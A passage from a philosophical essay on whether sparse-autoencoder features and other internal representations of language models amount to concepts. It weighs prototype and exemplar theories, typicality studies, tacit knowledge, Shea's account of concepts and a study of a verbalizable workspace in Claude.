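Rosch and Mervis's method gives these birds scores of 6, 5 and 3, exactly three times as large. Their score always equals the dot product of a thing's attributes with the category average, multiplied by the number of members. A feature that points towards the average bird therefore measures family resemblance.

Training can produce such directions. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) analyses a simplified deep network in which each learned axis acts as a prototype. An item's typicality on an axis is a weighted sum of its attributes, and each attribute's weight is an average over all the items, with more typical items counting more. The calculation also works fairly well on human data. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) applies it to 1,854 objects in a space built from people's judgements,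 and the results correlated with typicality ratings at a median of 0.55 across categories.

However, a projection has no maximum, whereas similarity to a prototype is greatest at the prototype and falls off in every direction. Doubling an activation doubles its projection. When Templeton's team steered Claude with the bridge feature, the activation was further along the bridge direction than that of any real passage, but it was also quite unlike the activation of any real passage about the bridge.

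The standard methods also favour prototypes. An activation x is nearer to a point a than to a point b exactly when

2(a − b) · x > ‖a‖² − ‖b‖²

This is a linear probe, with weights 2(a − b) and the right-hand side as its threshold, and every linear probe is equivalent to comparing distances to some pair of points. A probe can therefore find only categories that such a comparison could sort. In the emu example, no threshold on size separates birds at 1, 1 and 7 from mammals at 2, 4 and 9, so a probe on size would fail even if the network stored all six cases and used them correctly. The success of linear probes is weak evidence that networks use prototypes, although it shows that by some layer a straight boundary can separate the categories.

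Attention could give a transformer a form of exemplar structure. For each earlier token, an attention head takes the exponential of a match score, then divides by the total so that the attention weights add up to one. This is Nosofsky's formula with a match score in place of negative distance. If a prompt lists animals with their labels, a head that collects the labels in proportion to these weights is doing an exemplar calculation. Examples from training would have to be stored in the model's parameters, perhaps as separate features for robins and ostriches that each promote "bird". Dictionaries often contain narrow features like these, but the sparsity penalty can also produce them. Better evidence of exemplars would be that removing the ostrich feature made the model worse at classifying emus but not sparrows.

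Under the theory-theory, a concept would lie in the connections between features, and a feature's strength would matter less than what the feature depends on. Researchers could give a model a story about surgeons who make one unfamiliar animal look like another, then ask what the altered animal's offspring will look like. They could trace whether features for the animal's origin or its appearance determine the answer.

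### What does a feature's strength measure?

Suppose a bird feature has strength 5 on a passage about a robin and 2 on a passage about a penguin. The strength might be lower for the penguin because penguins are atypical birds, because the model has less evidence that the passage is about a bird, or because being a bird matters less to what comes next, but presumably not because penguins are only partly birds.

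For a property that comes in degrees, such as loudness or redness, Beckmann and Queloz expect a feature's strength to track how much of the property is present. For a particular thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, or a property that doesn't come in degrees, they take strength to reflect roughly how much evidence the input provides for it or how salient the input makes it for predicting the next token. On this account, the bird feature's strength doesn't measure how good an example of a bird the penguin is.

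Typicality, certainty and prominence probably go together in ordinary text, since a robin is both typical and easy to recognise as a bird. But they can vary independently. "The shape in the fog was possibly a robin" mentions a typical bird with little certainty, while "penguins are birds" mentions an atypical one with certainty. A researcher could vary the three separately and see which of them the feature's strength follows.

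Feature absorption complicates such a test. Common birds are presumably the most likely to get their own dictionary entries, so the general bird entry could activate most strongly on obscure birds, the reverse of what prototype theory predicts.

The evidence is clearer for properties that come in degrees. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, compared Llama 3 70B with people's ratings on 52 combinations of category and property, such as the size of animals. To build a scale for size, they subtracted the model's activation for an ant from its activation for a whale, and compared the activations for other animals with this difference. The resulting order correlated with the human ratings at a median of 0.82, and at more than 0.5 for 48 of the 52 combinations. The weakest result was for the age of clothing. This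 supports the first half of Beckmann and Queloz's distinction. However, the researchers supplied the ends of each scale, and a scale, like a probe, can recover information that the model doesn't use.

### Do models sort and rank things as people do?

Xu and colleagues took their activations from a task that works like a dictionary in reverse. They gave the model some descriptions paired with the right words, then a new description, and recorded the activation just before the model wrote its answer. Llama 3 70B gave the right word for 79.5% of everyday objects with one example and 89.5% with 24. When the only example paired the test description with a wrong label, the model copied the label. As the researchers added correct examples for other objects, it increasingly gave the right word instead, so it wasn't simply looking up the description in the prompt.

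They then took 962 of the objects, in 23 categories, and assigned each to the category whose average activation was nearest, leaving that object out of the average. This prototype method was right 90.6% of the time, compared with 77.9% for an older set of word vectors. An exemplar method did about as well, which is unsurprising if the categories form tight clusters, because the two methods differ mainly on outliers such as the emu. To find out which method describes the model better, one would have to check how the model itself categorizes only the objects on which the two methods disagree.

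The model's similarity judgements matched people's less closely. When people picked the odd one out of three objects, the model's activations predicted 52.4% of their choices, compared with a third for guessing. Because people disagreed with one another, the limit was about 68%. The predictions were worst when people had chosen by colour or texture, which the model could only have learned about from text.

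The category result may be less impressive than it looks, because a dictionary-style description often names the category, as when it calls a robin a songbird. An activation computed from that description could easily carry the same information. The researchers also warn that models don't necessarily use these representations when they generate ordinary text.

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, took 1,049 items in 34 categories from three classic psychology studies, including McCloskey and Glucksberg's. For each of more than 40 models, they grouped the items by the similarity of their activations and compared the groups with the human categories, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models scored about 0.55 on average at their best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, as well as or better than models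 a hundred times its size.

Shani and colleagues measured an item's typicality by how similar its vector was to the vector for its category's name, for example "robin" and "bird". The correlation with human ratings was below 0.2 for most models, and the layers that best separated categories matched those ratings less well than the input layer did. They conclude that models capture the boundaries of human categories but not their internal structure.

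The method may account for part of the failure. The angle between the vectors for "robin" and "bird" depends on many things besides typicality, such as one word being more general than the other. If we asked a current chatbot directly, it would presumably say that a robin is a typical bird, which would mean that the model has this information even though the angle doesn't reflect it.

Shani and colleagues also claim that models compress their categories more than people do. Their measure adds two quantities, and lower scores are better. The first is how many bits an item's category provides about which item it is. With eight animals in two groups of four, picking out one animal takes three bits, or two if we know its group, so the category provides one bit. The second is the average squared distance between items and the centre of their category in the model's space. The models' clusters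 scored lower than the human categories for every number of clusters. The researchers suggest that people give up efficiency for richer and more flexible concepts.

I don't think the comparison supports this. The clustering method chooses groups that make the second quantity small in the model's space, whereas nobody designed human categories such as furniture to be compact there. So it would have been surprising if the human categories had done better.

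Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, repeated the two tests with sparse autoencoder features. Their main results come from Gemma 3 270M, a very small model from Google. They measured the similarity of two words by the intersection over union of the words' active features. Although researchers value these features for being interpretable, the features recovered human categories no better than raw activations did, and their correlations with typicality were around zero for most categories.

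This doesn't show whether a feature's strength tracks typicality, because the method treats every feature as either on or off. A bird feature with strength 5 on "robin" and 2 on "penguin" would count as on for both. A simple test would be to record one bird feature's strength on each of Rosch's birds and compare the results with the human ratings.

Even a clear mismatch with human typicality ratings wouldn't show that a model lacks the concept, because typicality depends partly on experience. A child who grew up beside a penguin colony might consider penguins the most typical birds and robins rather odd, and we would still say that the child has the concept BIRD. A mismatch is better evidence that the model organises the category differently from the people psychologists have tested.

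### The pet fish problem

A guppy is an excellent example of a pet fish, but it isn't a typical pet or a typical fish. People also expect pet fish to be brightly coloured, which isn't part of the prototype for pets or for fish. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore used cases like this to argue that concepts can't be prototypes, because concepts must combine to form thoughts, and the prototype of a combination often doesn't follow from the prototypes of its parts. Some combinations, such as "chairs that were purchased on a Wednesday", don't seem to have a prototype at all.

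If features are prototypes and a network combines them by adding, the problem carries over. Take four attributes: being furry, being in a house, being brightly coloured and being in water. Let the direction for pets be (0.8, 1, 0.1, 0.1) and the one for fish (0, 0, 0.2, 1). Their sum is (0.8, 1, 0.3, 1.1). A guppy in a tank is (0, 1, 1, 1), and a dog in the bath is (1, 1, 0, 1), so

guppy: 0 + 1 + 0.3 + 1.1 = 2.4

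dog in the bath: 0.8 + 1 + 0 + 1.1 = 2.9

The dog ranks as the better pet fish. This problem differs from binding because a network could correctly record that "pet" modifies "fish" and still misrepresent what pet fish are like.

Bolik and colleagues tested something similar with phrases such as "yellow shovel". They reasoned that a yellow shovel is no less a shovel, so the features active on "shovel" should remain active when an adjective is added. In 200 sequences of phrases, each adding as many as five adjectives to a noun, the set of active features changed in ways that differed substantially from how people judge the concept to change. They conclude that, outside idealised settings, features don't simply accumulate as concepts are combined.

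However, losing features is not always a fault. To understand "pet fish", a model would need to drop any feature that led it to expect fish to live in the sea, and add one for bright colours. Someone who knows that people keep tropical fish for their looks can make these changes without deriving them from the prototypes of "pet" and "fish". The theory-theory emphasises such knowledge, and a network could supply it through a circuit that responds to the combination of the two concepts.

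A common reply to Fodor and Lepore is that a prototype is only part of a concept. Another part, the core, combines with other concepts, while the prototype helps with quick judgements about examples. A bird feature whose strength follows typicality would then be evidence about the prototype and not the core. Fodor thought that most concepts have no parts and get their content from their relation to the world. If he was right, a feature could be a concept of birds however its strength varied from robins to penguins.

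### Does "concept" name one kind of thing?

The philosopher Edouard Machery (2009) drew a more radical conclusion from the rivalry between the three accounts, arguing that people have prototypes, exemplars and theories, and that these are too different to belong to one kind. Samples of gold share many properties besides the ones we use to identify them, so chemists can make discoveries about gold in general. According to Machery, there are no such general discoveries to make about concepts, so psychologists should drop the term "concept" and study each kind of representation separately.

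Critics reply that his standard would also exclude respectable categories in other sciences, and that "concept" could name a kind defined by its role in thinking. Others accept the variety but keep the word "concept". Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis suggest that a concept might have a core that links a prototype, a theory and other bodies of information. Daniel Weiskopf thinks each of these bodies of information is a concept in its own right, so a person has several concepts of cats.

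If Machery is right, we should ask whether the bird feature works as a prototype, a stored case or part of a theory, not whether it is a concept in the psychologists' sense. His argument leaves the philosophers' question open, since he thinks they use "concept" to mean whatever allows a person to have thoughts about birds at all. On Laurence and Margolis's view, the feature could be the core of the bird concept. Its strength wouldn't have to follow typicality, but activating it would have to give the model access to the rest of what it represents about birds.

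Weiskopf's view is the easiest for a feature to satisfy, because a feature that worked as a prototype would already be one kind of bird concept. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the different cat concepts might not refer to the same animals, even though they are all supposed to be concepts of cats. A prototype may leave out very unusual cats that a theory would include. Similarly, a model's bird feature could easily be inactive on "kiwi" while a circuit elsewhere leads the model to say that a kiwi is a bird. Anyone who calls both the feature and the circuit the model's concept of a bird would then have to explain why they are about the same category.

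## Does a concept belong to a feature or to the whole system?

If a bird feature treats kiwis one way and a circuit elsewhere in the model treats them another way, it is odd to ask which of the two has the concept BIRD. When we say that a child has this concept, we mean the child, not a region of the child's brain. Similarly, perhaps only the model as a whole could have the concept, and the feature and the circuit help explain how it does.

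### Persons and their parts

Dennett drew the relevant distinction, between personal and subpersonal explanations, in *Content and Consciousness* (1969). Someone who touches a hot stove pulls their hand away because it hurts. This explanation is personal because it concerns what a person feels and does. A neuroscientist can also explain the movement by signals in the nerves and spinal cord. That explanation is subpersonal, and pain is not part of it, because no nerve is in pain. Both explanations can be true, but someone who mixes them will mistakenly look for the pain in the nerves.

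The distinction is useful even if a language model isn't a person. The whole model answers a question about a bridge, while a feature only takes a value and affects other values.

In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker objected to colleagues who write that the brain believes, decides or interprets things. In their view, only a whole human being or animal does so, just as it is the clock that keeps time, not its spring. They called crediting a part with such abilities the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes. On this view, saying that a feature understands sarcasm is a confusion, however good the evidence about the feature.

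The charge doesn't obviously apply to the claim that a feature *is* a concept, because being a concept is different from having one. On the view that concepts are mental representations, a thinker uses them to think. Calling something inside the thinker a concept doesn't imply that it thinks, just as calling a mark on paper a word doesn't imply that it reads. A defender of this view can therefore agree with Bennett and Hacker that only the whole thinks.

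Bennett and Hacker would reply that a mark is a word only because people use it according to rules, and that nobody inside the head uses the inner words. If we added a small inner reader, we would still have to explain how that reader understands them. Dennett's answer was that a part may do a simpler version of what the whole does, provided that its own parts do something simpler still, until we reach a job that a switch could do. The later layers of a network are readers in this limited sense. They compute something from a direction, and we don't have to suppose that they understand it.

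Bennett and Hacker have a stronger case if concepts are abilities, because a feature can at most underlie an ability, as muscles underlie the ability to swim.

### Being, realising and enabling

A researcher who connects a feature with a concept could be claiming that the feature is the concept, that it realises the model's concept, or that it enables the model to have one. In a game of chess, for example, a piece of carved wood realises the queen because of how the players move it, and a bottle top could do the same job. The table under the board enables the game but doesn't stand for anything in it.

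The claim that the feature is identical to the concept is the hardest to defend. Suppose we copied the bridge direction into another model whose later layers ignored it. The direction would be the same, but few people would say that the second model had gained the concept of a bridge. A defender could answer that the concept is the direction as the original model uses it, but that is close to saying that the direction realises the concept.

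Removing a feature can't show whether it realises a concept or merely enables it, because the model could lose the use of the concept in either case. Swapping features is more informative. If one feature realises the model's concept of France and another its concept of China, exchanging them should make the model treat France as China in everything it does with the concept. When Claude's Texas features were replaced with California features, it answered "Sacramento", but this tested only a single question.

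### Concepts that no single unit holds

A network might also have a concept that no single part realises. Freiesleben separates whether networks learn human concepts from where they store them. Engineers often adapt an image network trained for one task to another with little new data, which would hardly work if the network had learned only the quirks of its first dataset. But noise too faint for people to notice can make a classifier label a panda as a gibbon, so networks also rely on properties that people don't use. Some of these properties, such as a texture typical of sweaters, are still good evidence of what an image shows. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts.

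He is much more sceptical that single units store them. In network dissection, researchers compare the part of a picture where a unit is active with the part that people have marked as, say, a wheel. They score the match by intersection over union, which is the overlap divided by the total area the two parts cover. The best examples scored only about 0.3, and the researchers counted any score from 0.04 up as a match. If each part covers 100 squares of a picture, an overlap of eight squares is enough, since 8 ÷ 192 is about 0.042. Even in the network that did best, only a small fraction of units reached this threshold and only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit, yet as many as 37 units matched "airplane".

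Freiesleben also asks whether removing such units takes away the network's ability. In follow-up experiments, removing them lowered performance on the relevant class by about 8% on average, though by 50% in one case. Other researchers found that discouraging units from specialising in one class could even improve a network's performance.

A unit can contribute even if removing it has little effect, because networks often have several parts that do the same job. Similarly, an airliner can keep flying after one of its engines fails. Freiesleben's evidence also concerns single units in image classifiers. It doesn't count against directions, since a direction for aeroplanes could be spread over all 37 units. But it suggests that researchers may need to look for a concept in a group of parts, just as Lindsey's team had to combine several Texas features.

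### Tacit knowledge

If a concept has no single location in a network, the claim that the network has learned it may mean only that the network behaves as if it had. In 1990, the philosopher Martin Davies proposed an account of tacit knowledge that requires more than this behavior but less than an explicitly stored rule. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, applies Davies's account to language models.

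Davies set three conditions. First, the system's inputs and outputs must have meanings, as sentences do. Second, the system must be causally systematic, meaning that one internal mechanism handles all the inputs that call for the same output for the same reason. A network that memorised "Paris" separately for three differently worded questions about where the Eiffel Tower is would fail this condition, even though it would give the same answers as a network with one shared mechanism. Researchers can tell the two networks apart by intervening, because changing the shared mechanism changes all three answers, while changing one memorised entry changes only one. Third, inputs handled by the same mechanism must share an internal property that directs them to it.

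Davies thought that neural networks fail the third condition, because their activation for "coffee" differs between "a cup of coffee" and "drinking coffee". Budding proposes a weaker version of this condition, which requires only that inputs with similar meanings have nearby activations. For the second condition, she relies on a 2022 study by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who changed weights in the middle layers of a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in another city. The change carried over to paraphrases and mostly did not affect unrelated facts. In one example, the model placed the tower in Berlin and mentioned the Brandenburg Gate on the way there.

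Budding calls this evidence preliminary. Some edits failed to generalise or affected other facts. Peter Hase and colleagues later found that editing different layers worked about as well, so a successful edit doesn't show where the model had stored the fact. The reversal curse suggests a further limit, because an edit to how the model answers questions that name the tower and ask for the city doesn't change how it answers questions that name the city and ask for its landmarks. Meng's team may have changed a mechanism that many questions of the first kind share but the others don't use. Davies's condition applies to one pattern of inputs at a time, so a model can satisfy it for the first kind of question without having a single mechanism for the whole fact.

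Meeting all three conditions wouldn't show that models have concepts. Budding points out that speakers can have tacit knowledge of a grammatical rule without the concepts needed to state it, and she leaves open whether such states count as knowledge.

Gareth Evans illustrated the difference between belief and tacit knowledge with an example. A rat that has become ill from a certain food avoids it afterwards, and its state does nothing else. A person who believes that the food is poisonous can also warn a friend, put it out to kill rats, or eat a tiny amount every day to build up resistance. Like Stich, Evans thought that beliefs are available for many purposes, while tacit knowledge serves only one. On his view, for a reliable internal mechanism to support a belief, its information must also be available for whatever the thinker is trying to do, and that depends on the rest of the system.

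### Shea's account of thinking with concepts

Shea's account of human concepts also makes availability central. Shea starts from deliberation. When someone wonders which sport to take up, the concept SPORT gives them access to facts (ultimate frisbee is easy to start), to what the movements involve and to how they are likely to feel while playing. Shea distinguishes the stored information about a category from the representation that a thinker manipulates, and this representation activates only a small part of the stored information at a time.

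Much of that information comes from special-purpose systems, such as those that control movement, navigate or judge other people's moods. Deliberation brings their outputs together. For example, someone entering a party may see that the nearest group looks tense and choose a more awkward route round the room, which requires weighing an emotional expectation against a spatial one. Shea calls the shared space where such representations meet a "global playground". Thinking in it uses working memory, which holds only a few things at once, and the abilities to direct attention and monitor one's own thinking.

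In a commentary on the book, the philosopher Sarah Fisher asked what this means for language models, which seem to lack many of the systems that people use for simulation. They don't appear to have a map of physical space or representations of movement, and it is unclear whether they evaluate anything. In *Symposium on Concepts at the Interface*, Shea agrees that, on his account, current models can't think as people do. But he adds that it is hard to say what would count as a system for simulation. For example, a model that learns from text which colours resemble one another might gain a space in which it could simulate colours.

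Shea's main reply to Fisher is that "concept" is a theoretical term that we can define in more than one way. A rich definition would require everything Shea describes in people, including the playground and control over attention. A narrow one might require only general-purpose combination, the capacity to combine representations freely. Young children, computers and perhaps some animals would then have concepts too, but concepts in this sense would not be enough to give them the powerful kinds of thinking he describes.

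He doesn't choose between these definitions. His book begins by pointing to examples, the representations people combine when they deliberate, so he could be wrong about their properties, even about whether they can be freely recombined, and still be talking about the same things.

This makes it partly a matter of choice whether models have concepts, but it remains a matter of fact which of the listed capacities a model has and what they explain. A representation can't be freely combinable on its own, just as a piece of wood can't be a chess queen without the game. So even on the narrow definition, a feature could at most realise a concept, and whether it does depends on what the rest of the model can do with it.

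### A workspace inside Claude

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for such availability inside a model. They drew on global workspace theory, according to which many specialised processes in the brain run in parallel without awareness, and information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to all of them. The researchers asked whether some of a model's representations have the functions that the theory assigns to the workspace, but they take no position on whether models have experiences.

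They first looked for representations that the model could put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, is a refinement of the logit lens. For a given layer, the researchers measured how a small change to the activation affects the final activation at the same token and at all later ones, and averaged the result over 1,000 prompts. This gives a table of numbers, J. If h is the layer's activation and u the list of numbers by which the model scores a word at its final step, then

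score of the word = u · (Jh)

This description leaves out a rescaling step. Each word thus gets a direction at each layer that tends to make the model output that word, now or later.

Averaging over prompts separates a general readiness to say a word from effects specific to one prompt. If moving along a direction raises the score of "spider" by 3, 0 and 3 on three prompts, the average is 2. A direction with effects of 4, −4 and 0 averages zero, even though its effect on some individual prompts is larger. Gurnee and colleagues use the name J-space for the activations that can be built by combining a few of these word directions. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, usually no more than about 25 directions were active at once, and they never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations.

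The researchers then swapped one word's direction for another's. Suppose the direction for "spider" is (1, 0, 0), the one for "ant" is (0, 1, 0), and the activation is (5, 1, 7). The swap gives (1, 5, 7), leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. When Claude completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 such two-step questions, these swaps produced the answer that fit the new middle step 70% of the time.

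To test whether the word directions matter more than other directions that carry the same information, the researchers split Claude's representation of each unspoken middle step into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part, which held roughly 10–15% of the variance, changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the much larger remainder changed it on 28%, and on 6% when the researchers held the J-space part at its original value. Most of the remainder's effect therefore passed through the J-space.

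The test closest to Evans's example about poison checked whether one swap would change the answers to several different questions. The researchers swapped the directions for France and China in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and the model gave China's each time. They repeated this with countries, months, animals and number words, using four questions for each category. The swapped-in item's answer came first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swap worked most often for countries and least often for number words. Failures were concentrated where the original word was only weakly present in the J-space beforehand, so the model may have represented those items some other way.

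### Is that system-level availability?

The France swap comes close to the substitution test for realising a concept, since the same exchange correctly changed the answers to several different questions. It worked in only about half the trials, even at double strength, so the results support the claim for some concepts and leave it open for others. Its success also depended on later layers being able to look up a capital, a language or a continent from the same direction.

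The study also found that the model used some information without making it available. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then called the passage French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another experiment, Claude broke lines of text at about the right width although no number appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared there, and changing them changed the answer. Before the question, the model's information about line length resembles tacit knowledge, or the rat's avoidance of the food.

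Removing the ten strongest word directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to write, had a similarly selective effect. Claude could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on the two-step questions fell to near zero when the researchers removed the directions over the widest range of layers. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its steps, presumably because the text then held information that the J-space would otherwise have had to hold.

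Some of this follows from the method, as the researchers acknowledge. They selected directions for their effect on the model's output, so changing those directions would be expected to change its reports. It is more surprising that the same directions carry reasoning steps that don't appear in the output. The lens also finds only concepts with one-token names, and it doesn't show how the model relates them. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show what has eight legs. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether the contents of the J-space combine into structured thoughts, which both Evans's constraint and Shea's narrow definition require.

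Anthropic studied its own models, but it invited outside experts to comment, and Neel Nanda, who leads a language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open model. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory of the workspace in the brain, call the finding a landmark in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). They accept that the J-space makes information globally available in their sense, but they also list differences. People can usually hold three or four items in mind, while the J-space has about 25 directions, though these often overlap in meaning. When Claude read lists of unrelated words, only about six were present at any point across all the layers, and one or two in a single layer. The brain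 also sustains its workspace by feeding signals back to earlier areas, which a transformer can't do while processing a single token.

Shea's rich definition requires more than a workspace. The J-space gives Claude something like working memory and some control over it. When told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the model had "orange" in its J-space during the copying. When told to ignore a concept, it often still had the concept there, as people do when they try not to think of something. But the lens can find only words, whereas Shea's playground also holds images, movements and feelings. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the workspace may be verbal because a language model can only produce words, and predict that models able to generate images could develop a visual component.

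A small fraction of the features in sparse autoencoders have directions that align with the J-space. The rest are mostly features for syntax and other routine processing, so most features are poor candidates for realising a concept, however well they track their labels. The bridge feature might be one of the better candidates. Researchers could test this by splitting it, as they split the representations of unspoken steps, and checking which part lets the model answer different questions about the bridge.

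It is also less clear what the whole system is in a language model than in a person. Gurnee and colleagues found that the workspace already exists after training on text, before developers train the model to act as an assistant. After that later training, but not before, the assistant's reactions, such as concern for the user's safety, appear in the J-space while the model is still reading a user's message. So if concepts belong to whatever has the workspace, they belong to the network and not only to the character that talks to users. Similarly, a novelist supplies the concepts that characters use, but a character may lack some of the novelist's concepts.

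### Defining a concept and misapplying it

A model could have a workspace and still use a concept so badly that we would hesitate to credit it with the concept. Marina Mancoridis, Bec Weeks, Keyon Vafa and Sendhil Mullainathan looked for such failures in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

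The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of biases. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers then asked each model to classify examples, produce its own and edit others, using only the concepts it had defined correctly. On a scale where 1 means no better than chance, the average error rate was 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 each for producing and editing. In a separate test, models judged whether their own examples were genuine, and their inconsistency rates ranged from almost zero to 0.64.

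Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so someone who can answer a few well-chosen questions has normally understood the concept. If models can misunderstand in ways that no person would, the same answers are much weaker evidence of understanding. A model could then recite a definition without understanding the concept, just as Brandom's parrot squawks without understanding.

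A scaled rate of 0.55 means wrong answers in only a little over a quarter of cases, because guessing between two options is wrong half the time. So the models used the concepts much better than chance, and having a concept can come in degrees. People also fail in this way more often than the argument allows. Students who can define the sunk cost fallacy (carrying on with something because of what one has already spent on it) often overlook it in an example or commit it themselves. Without a comparison with people on the same questions, it is hard to say how unusual the models' errors are. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, and later ones may well do better.

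The study does undermine any attempt to establish concept possession from a single kind of performance, whether it is a definition or the activity of a feature. The J-space results suggest one way a model might define a concept correctly but fail to apply it. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model could recall a fact in one step without the J-space, but could not do tasks that required it to carry an unspoken result forward. Reciting a familiar definition may be closer to recall, while finding a word that fits both the rhyme and the sense of a poem seems to require more than recall. If so, removing the strongest J-space directions should make the model misapply concepts more often while its definitions stay correct.

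Researchers could also compare what is active inside a model when it defines a concept, such as rhyme, and when it misapplies that concept. If the same representation is active both times, the fault probably lies in how later layers use it, and the model has the concept but uses it unreliably. If the active representations have nothing in common, the model may have one representation for talking about rhyme and another for rhyming, and calling either one its concept of rhyme would be misleading.
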